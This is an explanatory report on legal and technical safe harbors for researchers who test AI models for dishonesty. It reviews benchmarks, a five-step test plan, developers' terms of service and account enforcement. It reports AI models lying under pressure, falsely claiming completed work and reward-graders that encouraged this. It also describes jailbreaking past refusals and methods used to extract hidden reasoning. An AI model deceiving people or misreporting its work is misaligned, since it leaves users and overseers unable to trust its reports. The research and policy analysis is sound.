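# Safe harbor protections for independent researchers who test AI models for dishonesty

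## What testing a model for dishonesty involves, and why permission matters

A safe harbor, in AI research, is a promise not to punish people who test an AI model in good faith. A company can make the promise about its own products, or a legislature can write it into law. It protects independent researchers, meaning academics, journalists, nonprofit staff and others who examine a released model without being employed, paid or selected by its developer. They need it because the most widely used models run on the developers' own computers, so a researcher normally has to open an account and accept a contract to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If the developer concludes the testing broke the contract, it can close the account or sue.

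Tests for dishonesty can easily conflict with these contracts. To find out whether a model will lie, a tester usually has to give it a reason to lie and keep trying when it declines. This can look much like misuse to a company's monitoring staff.

### Dishonesty and error

A model is dishonest when its output misleads in a way that its own knowledge, reasoning or actions contradict. A wrong answer alone does not show dishonesty, because a model that gives the wrong year for a battle may have learned the wrong year. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error from lying by comparing the truth *T*, the model's belief *B* and its statement *S*. The model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*, and it lies when *S* ≠ *B* and the statement is meant to pass as true.

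People still disagree about whether language models believe anything. Ren and colleagues avoid this question by treating an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. If the model's answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and don't count a lie. They build intent into the scenarios instead of trying to prove it for each answer, for instance by asking for a press statement that the public would read and trust.

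The distinction between accuracy and honesty matters because developers have often reported factual accuracy as if it were honesty. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer that treated accuracy as a measure of honesty could therefore wrongly conclude that its larger models were more honest.

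Agents are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. A tester can often check an agent's claims against the log of its actions, without determining what the agent "believed". If the agent reports that it reviewed a file but the log shows that it never opened the file, the report is false.

### Some outside investigations

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, has 1,500 examples. The team published 1,000 and held back 500 to catch models that had merely adapted to the public ones. Each example pairs a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, with neutral questions about the same fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure. In one, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user a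 false story. In another, the model has already stated a falsehood and is tested on whether it will stand by it. Others ask for invented statistics or disinformation.

A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the answer to a neutral prompt. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, and those that were neither lies nor explicitly honest were evasions, refusals or cases with no stable belief. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated verdict 86.4% of the time, which is accurate enough to show that lying was common but not to distinguish two models a few points apart. The benchmark also counts only false statements, so it misses models that mislead by leaving something out.

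Models can also make false reports about their own actions. In April 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, published an investigation of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had claimed to take actions it never took. They tested a pre-release version, which ordinary outsiders could not access. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI traced the false claims to training graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

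Smyth and colleagues, most of them at Tara Research and the Mila institute in Quebec, then checked whether later models still did it. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each job 20 times per model. All the jobs could be completed, and no prompt asked for a lie. The software log recorded which files had come into view, and a file counted as touched if even one distinctive line from it had appeared. The agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

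The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%, so a user who trusted the false claim could have shipped a serious fault. Smyth and colleagues caution against applying these rates to all agent work, because they made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably.

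*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a motive increases deception. It has 1,532 tasks in two versions each, identical except that one contains an inducement: pressure, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. In one task, an editor warns that missing a deadline will count as failure and may get the agent replaced. Across nine models and three families of task, the inducements raised the rate of deception by an average of 41.64 percentage points. GPT 5.6-Sol's rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8% when it reported on its use of tools, and Grok 4.5's rose from 3.09% to 99.64% on long tasks. A researcher who used only the neutral versions of those long tasks would have ranked Grok 4.5 among the most honest of the nine models.

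Both 2026 studies used a Claude model as the judge and included Claude models among those tested. Xu and colleagues compared 100 of the judge's verdicts with those of human volunteers and found 97% agreement. Smyth and colleagues computed file coverage without a judge. A researcher who lost an Anthropic account could lose access to both the judge and the Claude models under test.

### Why outsiders test when developers already do

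Developers publish honesty results, including some unflattering ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed system prompts to assert things it knew to be false. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's testing, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI (2025) also described an exercise in which it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models.

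Developers choose which tests to run on their own models and which results to publish. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares this to companies grading their own homework and adds that they do not release evaluations others could reproduce. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much outside evaluators contribute, though it examined subjects such as bias and privacy and did not look at honesty. It reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, and found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

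The o3 case is more direct evidence because OpenAI had reported a remedy, and outsiders could check how far it carried over to later models. The GPT-5.6 models, released after the remedy, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled by what they said or left out in 93.6%.

Collecting complaints is cheaper than testing a model directly and needs no account with the developer. *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026), a Common Dreams news report, describes a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, that found nearly 700 incidents of AI "scheming" in public posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Such posts show that deception reaches real users, but researchers can't use them to calculate how often it happens, because nobody knows how many conversations went unposted. The posts also leave out lies that users didn't notice.

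### A five-step test plan

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary paid account wants to know whether a commercial model lies to its users. A thorough plan would have five steps.

1. Ask questions with known answers and record the false claims. Asking each question several times, without pressure, also establishes what the model "believes", and everything later depends on that baseline.

2. Give the model a role and a motive to mislead. It might play a sales agent whose product has a defect, or an assistant that will lose its job if a report is late. The researcher then compares its statements with the baseline.

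3. Persist after the model refuses or a filter intervenes. Refusals leave holes in the data. When Xu and colleagues piled four inducements onto Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suspect that the combination made the manipulation obvious, and a single, subtler inducement got through more often. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five jobs on security grounds and so yielded 40 runs where other models yielded 100. To fill such holes the researcher rewords the request or approaches it from another side, and may end up writing a jailbreak: an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent.

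4. Ask for the model's hidden reasoning and compare it with the answer. Many models write working text before they reply, and developers often withhold it or show only a summary. It can settle what the answer leaves open. In one case that Common Dreams reports, a user caught Gemini denying where it had obtained personal information, while its visible reasoning stated that it must not reveal the source. Ren and colleagues point out that tests of this kind do not work on every model, since the reasoning may be censored or unavailable.

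5. Train a lie detector on the model's outputs. The researcher labels a large set of answers as honest or dishonest and trains a second program to tell them apart. Anthropic has tested lie-detection techniques on models that generate statements they believe to be false. An outsider doing the same with a commercial model would have to collect its answers in bulk and use them as training material.

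Asking a model factual questions is hard to distinguish from everyday use. Inventing a motive and working around refusals are forms of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and report its flaws. Requesting hidden reasoning and collecting outputs in bulk also make developers worry that someone is copying the model.

### The rules and the two promises

Two documents normally govern this work. The terms of service are the contract the user accepts. The usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, and it binds the user because the terms of service incorporate it. A breach of either can end access or lead to a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observe that AI developers have more control here than earlier internet companies did. People can use a search engine without an account,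 and posts on a social network are often public, but only the person who asked can see a chatbot's answers.

Longpre and colleagues, who launched an open letter on the subject in March 2024, distinguish two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbor is a commitment not to bring legal claims against good-faith research that follows stated rules. A technical safe harbor is a commitment not to suspend or restrict the accounts used for such research, and to offer review and appeal if that happens anyway. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still shut an account partway through testing, and a researcher with a working account may still hesitate to publish if a lawsuit is possible. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people leave useful, lawful work undone because they fear the consequences.

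Both promises cover only good-faith research, which means testing to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues took this definition from a 2022 US Justice Department policy on computer security and extended it to cover unwanted behavior by AI systems.

### An idea from software security

Security researchers have long looked for weaknesses in other people's software by attacking it, and some companies responded with legal threats and lawsuits, including against academics. Over time, many companies adopted vulnerability disclosure policies, which set rules for how outsiders may test their systems and report what they find. Typically the researcher must test only the systems the policy lists, leave other people's data alone, disrupt nothing, report any vulnerability promptly and keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In exchange, the company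 treats the testing as authorized and does not sue. The protection depends on what the researcher did, not on who the researcher is, so claiming to do research does not protect a criminal.

Safe harbors designed for traditional security research fit dishonesty testing poorly. The researcher logs in with a valid account, types a question and reads the answer, without breaking into anything. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most developers' existing safe harbors covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts, which do not include a false answer to an authorized customer.

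Dishonesty may also have no specific flaw to patch. A security hole is usually in a particular place in the code, where an engineer can close it and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's rate of dishonesty varies with the circumstances, as it did when GPT 5.6-Sol went from 2.2% to 36.8%. Developers can lower such rates through training, as OpenAI did with o3, but Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, because they think the pressure to appear finished is present throughout the later stage of training. The 90-day wait therefore makes less sense for dishonesty. It is meant to keep attackers from using a hole before the company closes it, whereas a user who relies on an agent's false report is better off knowing at once.

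Researchers sometimes can't tell whether the developer would accept a finding as a flaw. When a model asserts a falsehood because a business customer instructed it to in the system prompt, engineers may disagree about whether the model was being dishonest or following instructions. If the disclosure policy simply invites reports of "vulnerabilities," the researcher has to guess which view the company will take.

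Safe harbors for security research require researchers to avoid harm, and that duty is comparatively easy to meet when testing for dishonesty. A researcher can run all five steps with invented characters and files, without touching a stranger's data or interrupting a service. Scope is more difficult, so the commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed would protect research into the AI system's behavior, including behavior that the usage policy forbids users to elicit.

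## Which terms of service the tests can break

A researcher who ran the whole five-step plan on ChatGPT and Claude would break written rules at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company forbids factual questions, but both forbid working around safeguards without permission. Anthropic also forbids training a lie detector on Claude's answers without its permission. Whether much of the rest of the plan is allowed depends on how one reads a few short phrases in the terms.

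### The documents that apply

Individuals who sign up for ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, or a separate version if they live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Those who sign up for Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025. Researchers who send requests from their own software use an API (application programming interface), and both companies have separate business contracts for API customers.

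The usage policy applies in addition to either contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, also covers people who use Claude inside another company's product. A researcher who tests a shop's sales chatbot may therefore fall under Anthropic's policy even if they have never opened an Anthropic account. The law firm Marks & Clerk points out in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that users' behavior can also put a business at risk.

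Even when the questions are harmless, the type of account can determine whether a test breaks the terms. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users to "[a]utomatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic forbids access by bots and scripts, except through an API key or where it has given explicit permission. Most researchers would script a benchmark as large as MASK rather than type it by hand, and running that script through either company's website breaks the terms. The API is the better choice for running tests in bulk.

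The table compares the plan with the two companies' wording. Quotations dated January 2026 come from OpenAI's Terms of Use, those dated October 2025 from Anthropic's consumer terms, and those dated November 2026 from the usage policies.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask questions with known answers | Permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" (Nov. 2026) | No clause against it; scripts only through the API (Oct. 2025) | Allowed |
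| 2. Give the model a role and a motive to mislead | "unsolicited safety testing"; "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" (Nov. 2026) | "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person" (Nov. 2026) | Unclear; safest with invented people and firms |
| 3. Persist after a refusal or filter | "circumventing our safeguards" (Nov. 2026); "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" (Jan. 2026) | "Intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" (Nov. 2026) | Barred without permission, though simple rewording is unclear |
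| 4. Ask for hidden reasoning | "attempt to extract protected reasoning" (Nov. 2026) | "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" (Oct. 2025) | Reading what the product displays is allowed; extraction is barred at OpenAI and unclear at Anthropic |
| 5. Train a lie detector on outputs | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (Jan. 2026) | "Use outputs to train an AI model" (Nov. 2026) | Barred at Anthropic without permission; probably allowed at OpenAI |

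### "Unsolicited safety testing"

OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" in a list headed "Protect people". The list follows a statement that everyone has a right to safety and the words "So you cannot use our services for". Its entries include threats, weapons development and real-money gambling. The testing ban comes near the end, directly before "circumventing our safeguards".

The phrase was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. In a July 2024 copy on the website WiredWhite, OpenAI told users not to circumvent safeguards unless it supported the work, as it did for experts in its Red Teaming Network, or the work related to research that met stated conditions. OpenAI's changelog lists only one revision between those dates, in January 2025, described as clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws. OpenAI therefore most likely added the ban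 and dropped the exception in the October 2025 rewrite. The ban remains, word for word, in the November 2026 version.

OpenAI does not define the phrase, which has at least two plausible meanings. The ban may cover someone who uses ChatGPT to probe a third party's systems uninvited, since the list is about protecting people and another entry concerns breaching "another's system or property". A broader reading would also cover tests of OpenAI's own models, and the neighboring entry about OpenAI's safeguards supports it. Under that reading, a researcher who gives a GPT model a motive to lie has broken the policy even if no safeguard intervened.

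The 2026 policy permits "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking, and product development, within these boundaries". This helps the researcher, since measuring how often a model lies is plainly model evaluation. But the sentence is in a section about training other models, so "these boundaries" may mean only that section's limits, and the sentence may give no relief from the bans elsewhere. The word "unsolicited" implies that OpenAI solicits some testing, and it does so through the Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March 2026 for reports of abuse and safety risks (OpenAI, 2026). No outsider can rule out the broad reading, and a cautious university lawyer would assume it.

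### Giving the model a reason to lie

Rules against deception mostly concern deceiving people. OpenAI introduces its ban on "deceit" with a sentence about uses that "manipulate or deceive people", and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude "to deceive any person". If a model plays a sales agent and lies to a customer invented by the researcher, nobody is deceived. Similarly, the section on deceptive campaigns that Anthropic added in November 2026 forbids fake personas set up to mislead people about who is behind a message, but a persona that exists only in a test prompt misleads no one but the model.

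Anthropic's rules on disinformation are harder to satisfy because they forbid users to "create or disseminate" it, so producing the falsehood is enough. A pressure prompt that asks for a false press statement about a real company falls within that wording even if the researcher deletes the answer. Using invented companies largely avoids the problem, except perhaps in medicine, where a separate clause forbids creating false or misleading information "related to medical, health, or science issues", whether or not it concerns a real person or firm. Honesty tests on medical questions, where a lie could seriously harm a patient, therefore come closest to a breach. Anthropic does exempt clearly disclosed fiction, but it states that exemption in the clause on impersonation.

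A study that measured whether volunteers believe a model's lies would deceive real people, at least until the debriefing. If the researcher told the volunteers that a person had written the answers, the study would also break OpenAI's rule against presenting output as human work.

### Working around a refusal

Anthropic's policy prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorization. Anthropic gives jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads) as examples. Being blocked by a safeguard "does not by itself indicate a violation".

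Rewording a refused request falls between ordinary use and bypassing a safeguard. When Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some of the file-review jobs, a tester might reasonably have described the job more clearly and tried again, as any customer would. A script that tries 200 phrasings until one gets through looks much more like a bypass. Neither company states how many attempts, or what kind, would make rewording a bypass. It is also uncertain whether a model's trained reluctance to lie counts as a guardrail the way a separate filter does, though OpenAI's ban on bypassing "safety mitigations" is broad enough to include it.

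Anthropic's policy has an exemption for security research, but it applies only to the section on breaking into computer systems. The ban on jailbreaks is in another section, "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", which has no such exemption. Researchers can ask for authorization, but the two programs for adjusted safeguards that Anthropic names cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### Hidden reasoning and the lie detector

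OpenAI's new clause on hidden reasoning forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. Reading the summary that ChatGPT displays involves none of these. It is less clear whether researchers may ask the model to reveal the rest, and the extraction campaign that preceded the clause suggests that OpenAI interprets it broadly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the people behind that campaign, in July 2026, manipulated conversations until the reasoning appeared on screen, without breaking encryption or entering a database. In some cases they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decipher it in another. If OpenAI regards that as circumvention, a skilled prompt can be enough to break the clause.

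The ban makes step 4 much less useful at OpenAI, and it may also have become hard to break. OpenAI ran automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, as OKdiario reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The success rate of attacks on the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

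Reverse-engineering clauses are older and vaguer. OpenAI forbids attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models, except where the law overrides the ban. Recording a model's answers does not reveal its components, but extracting a hidden system prompt might.

The two companies' terms differ most on the lie detector. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" for any purpose without prior authorization. The ban covers even a small classifier that labels Claude's statements as honest or dishonest. It also covers a detector trained on verdicts Claude gave as a judge, as it did in both 2026 studies of deception by agents. A researcher could train the detector on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, but then could not be sure that it works on Claude.

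OpenAI limits its ban to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services", which a lie detector is not. Its June 2025 contract for API customers likewise restricts only models that compete with the company's products. However, OpenAI's new section also covers labels, scores and rubrics used in training, and it applies when outputs from an evaluation "are later used or supplied" for that purpose. If a researcher has a GPT model grade the honesty of a free rival model and gives the grades to the rival's makers, who train on them, that breaks the policy, even though the aim was to make a model more truthful. The wording leaves unclear whether posting the grades online, where the same makers might find them, would also break it.

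### Extra accounts and publication

Testers sometimes want several accounts, for example to check whether a model treats a new customer differently from an old one. Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts only when the purpose is to avoid detection, circumvent guardrails or send near-identical inputs that already violate the policy. It also forbids opening a new account to get around a ban. A team that shares one login breaks both companies' consumer terms. OpenAI also requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, so a public website where volunteers try to make GPT lie might need it.

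Publishing results might also breach Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A finding that Claude lied in a quarter of tests could cause such harm. But the clause appears in a list of ways people may not access or use the service, and publishing an article is not obviously a use of Claude, so Anthropic would have to stretch the clause to cover a paper. The wording is still broad enough to worry a researcher without a lawyer. OpenAI's terms require users to follow a separate Sharing & Publication Policy.

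### The ban on cruelty to models

In a pressure test, a tester may threaten an agent with replacement, then repeat the threat in hundreds of runs. Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a change announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company does not claim that Claude suffers. Marks & Clerk say it is uncertain whether models have moral status, but thinks a small chance that they do justifies a modest precaution.

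Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" should not affect honesty research. Anthropic has explained that the ban is meant for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and that it does not cover model testing and research, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. That exception is stated in the announcement, but the only support for it in the policy clause is the word "needless". That word should be enough to protect a test with a written protocol, though a researcher with a thinner protocol might have more trouble. Shortly before the change, a project called an "AI torture chamber" had used a research finding about a "pain axis" in models to torment chatbots, as Engadget reports in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026).

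Anthropic's main means of enforcement is Claude's ability to end abusive conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool. A long pressure test on either product could therefore be cut off partway through, whatever its purpose, leaving a gap in the data.

### Other developers

The rules on copying and training vary more widely across the industry. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects such clauses from a range of companies. The quoted versions date from 2023 and 2024, so a researcher should check for newer ones before relying on them.

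| Developer and version | Operative words | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API terms, May 2024 | "develop models that compete with the Services"; "extract or replicate the underlying models" | A lie detector is probably allowed; extracting hidden reasoning is unclear |
| Meta, Llama 2 license, July 2023 | "to improve any other large language model" | Bars step 5 only if the outputs improve another language model |
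| Microsoft, Services Agreement, July 2024 | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" | Bars step 5 if the detector becomes a service |
| Cohere for AI, Aya Expanse policy, October 2024 | "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes", including to "benchmark" | May bar a commercial tester's benchmark; leaves noncommercial work alone |

Meta lifted its restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and asked instead that derivative models carry the Llama name. Llama is also an open-weight model, so a researcher can run it on private hardware, where Meta can't monitor conversations or close the researcher's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the most restrictive and forbade automated tools altogether.

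### Why developers want these clauses

The clauses on training exist to limit competition. In 2023, Stanford researchers used distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a strong model's answers, to build Alpaca, a compact model with output similar to ChatGPT's. Henderson and Lemley note the irony that companies that trained on other people's content now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

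OpenAI also cites safety, because a copied model may keep the original's skill at cyberattacks, for example, but lose the safeguards against misusing it. The July campaign shows that people are trying to extract information from its models. Infobae reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 accounts over two days, and a related group of more than 15,000 users. The evidence for protecting hidden reasoning in particular is more mixed. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and one on the summaries that ordinary users see. OKdiario reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, but after further training it did better only at the highest computing budget and worse at smaller ones.

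Bans on circumvention make up for weak safeguards, giving the developer contractual grounds to act when the safeguards fail. Safeguards fail easily, and they cannot catch some misuse even in principle, since a fraudulent email can be identical to an innocent one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards, along with threats and weapons development, among the conduct the company may prohibit. If a developer excused everyone who claimed to be doing research, many people would soon make that claim falsely.

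Liability concerns also influence these terms. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 revision as part of an effort to protect itself from claims over legal advice, and notes that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. Henderson and Lemley had earlier found models giving medical, financial and legal advice that their makers' terms prohibited. Developers evidently write some prohibitions more broadly than they enforce them. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers, but not a safe basis for planning a study.

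### Whether a court would enforce them

California law governs OpenAI's terms. To win a breach of contract claim under that law, a company has to show that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the user broke the contract, and that the breach caused it a loss.

The first two points are easy to prove against a researcher who opened an account and received the service. They are harder to prove against someone who only used a shop's chatbot or downloaded a published set of transcripts, because terms of service bind only the people who dealt with the company, not everyone who receives the model's output. Proving breach depends on the clause. A jailbreak is a fairly clear case, but "unsolicited safety testing" is ambiguous, and courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

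A claim against an honesty researcher looks weakest on the question of loss. The researcher paid for the computing time, and the staff hours the company spent investigating the account would rarely amount to much. The company's larger loss would be customers who left after reading that the model lies, but to recover that money, the company would have to argue that a researcher owes compensation for the effects of an accurate report. Damages are easier to imagine if a competitor trained a product on the model's outputs.

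A company can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without having to put a figure on its loss. OpenAI's terms require most disputes to go to private arbitration after a 60-day attempt at settlement, but they let the company go directly to court for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against. Anthropic's consumer terms require the user to cover the company's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from a "breach or alleged breach". They cap what Anthropic owes the user at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI requires only businesses and organizations to cover its losses, and only for third-party claims. A university that holds the account would count as an organization.

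Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these restrictions would fail because the companies probably do not own what they are trying to control. Copyright probably does not protect a model's output, and it may not protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the output to the user. A company that forbids certain uses of that output is relying on contract alone to control material that copyright does not protect. Federal copyright law can override state contract law in that situation, under a doctrine called preemption. Courts disagree about how far preemption extends, so the result may depend on which region's federal appeals court hears the case. Clauses that block competitors are also open to challenge under antitrust law and the rule against misusing copyright.

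Developers' record of enforcement up to late 2024 fits this view. They had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. They had obvious opportunities, such as when people used image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent, in breach of almost every license. The San Francisco City Attorney sued over such pictures, but the model makers did not. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains this, given how rich the companies are. They do not rule out the simpler explanation that closing an account is quicker than suing and usually achieves what the company wants.

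The argument is strongest for the lie detector, because a ban on training restricts what people do with uncopyrighted text. It is weaker for jailbreaks and the extraction of hidden reasoning, where the company is controlling access to its own computers, and the law treats access differently from copying. The company might also be able to use anti-hacking and copyright statutes, although Henderson and Lemley expect these to be of little help.

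They are also ambivalent about the result. If the terms were unenforceable, good-faith researchers would have one less thing to fear, but developers would lose a tool against people who do harm. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. No court had tested the argument when they wrote. A researcher who relied on it would have to raise it as a defendant, and winning would not restore the account, because OpenAI reserves the right to suspend anyone it determines has breached its terms, without first going to court.

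## How accounts are restricted, and what that does to the evidence

Enforcement often starts when a program flags a request, before any employee has read the conversation. The company may then warn the user, delay or change the model's answers, or end the user's access. Any appeal comes after that. A researcher can lose data at each step, and the scenarios that put the most pressure on a model are the most likely to look like abuse.

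Few of the public cases involve honesty testing. In the closest one, OpenAI sent warnings in September 2024 to people who asked its o1 model about its reasoning, as a researcher would in step 4 of the test plan. In the other cases, the people who lost accounts at Midjourney, Google and OpenAI were testing for copyright infringement, writing software or studying a television. Those cases show how companies enforce their rules, but not how often they enforce them against honesty researchers.

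### From a flag to a suspension

OpenAI describes how it restricts access to GPT-5 in a guide for API developers. The guide is undated, but its sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra, a 2026 model. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to GPT-5.

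OpenAI added these checks to stop people from obtaining hazardous information, so they should not affect a test in which a model lies about a late report, but they might affect a test of whether a model is honest about toxic chemicals. The warning period gives the researcher time to stop, but stopping means giving up that part of the test. Because the penalty falls on the organization, one student's prompts could cause a whole laboratory to lose access.

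OpenAI also has milder measures. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, the user gets no text. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code for one of the business's customers. When OpenAI is confident that a customer has broken the rules, it can block that code without restricting the business. OpenAI could therefore block a researcher who is testing a shop's chatbot, even if the researcher has never had an OpenAI account. According to the guide, OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI currently describes such blocks as a response to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, which limits the risk for most honesty tests.

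When a researcher gets no answer from a model, they may not know why. Longpre and colleagues list three possible causes that look the same from outside: a filter caught the input, the model declined to answer, or the user interface cut the answer short. In an honesty test, a model's refusal to lie is a result, and arguably a good one. But if a filter blocks the question before it reaches the model, the researcher learns nothing about the model's honesty, and counting the block as a refusal will overstate how often the model declines to lie.

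### OpenAI's warnings about o1's reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models with hidden reasoning, in September 2024. Within days, users who asked about that reasoning reported emails from OpenAI saying it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* (Strawberry was the model's code name). Marco Figueroa of Mozilla complained on Twitter about receiving one, the news site 80 Level reports. His complaint mentioned his jailbreaking attempts, which OpenAI could reasonably call circumvention.

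Other people seem to have been flagged for much less. One user blamed the words "reasoning trace", and some said "reasoning" alone was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat window after telling the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace, according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. OpenAI's system was therefore probably reacting to the phrase and not to what he wanted. A researcher carrying out step 4 would find it hard to avoid such phrases.

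The emails told users to halt the activity and said that they might lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", OpenAI's internal name for o1, after further violations. This threat is narrower than closing the whole account, and the reports describe warnings, not suspensions. But a researcher who receives such an email has to choose between finishing the comparison and keeping access to the model for other tests.

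OpenAI said it had hidden the reasoning after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Its staff can read the raw text, but outsiders see a summary written by a second model, which may leave out the contradiction a tester is looking for. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected at the time that he could no longer see how the model had evaluated a complex prompt.

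### The covert limits on Claude Fable 5

People who received an o1 warning knew that OpenAI had flagged them, but in June 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". A passage in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, disclosed that the model would give weaker help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length.

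Anthropic said it could modify the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments inside the running model that push its behavior in a chosen direction), or use a version of the model with a small part of its weights retrained. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Fable 5's other new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, and users could see when these safeguards intervened. An honesty researcher is most likely to encounter the distillation safeguard, in steps 4 and 5 of the test plan.

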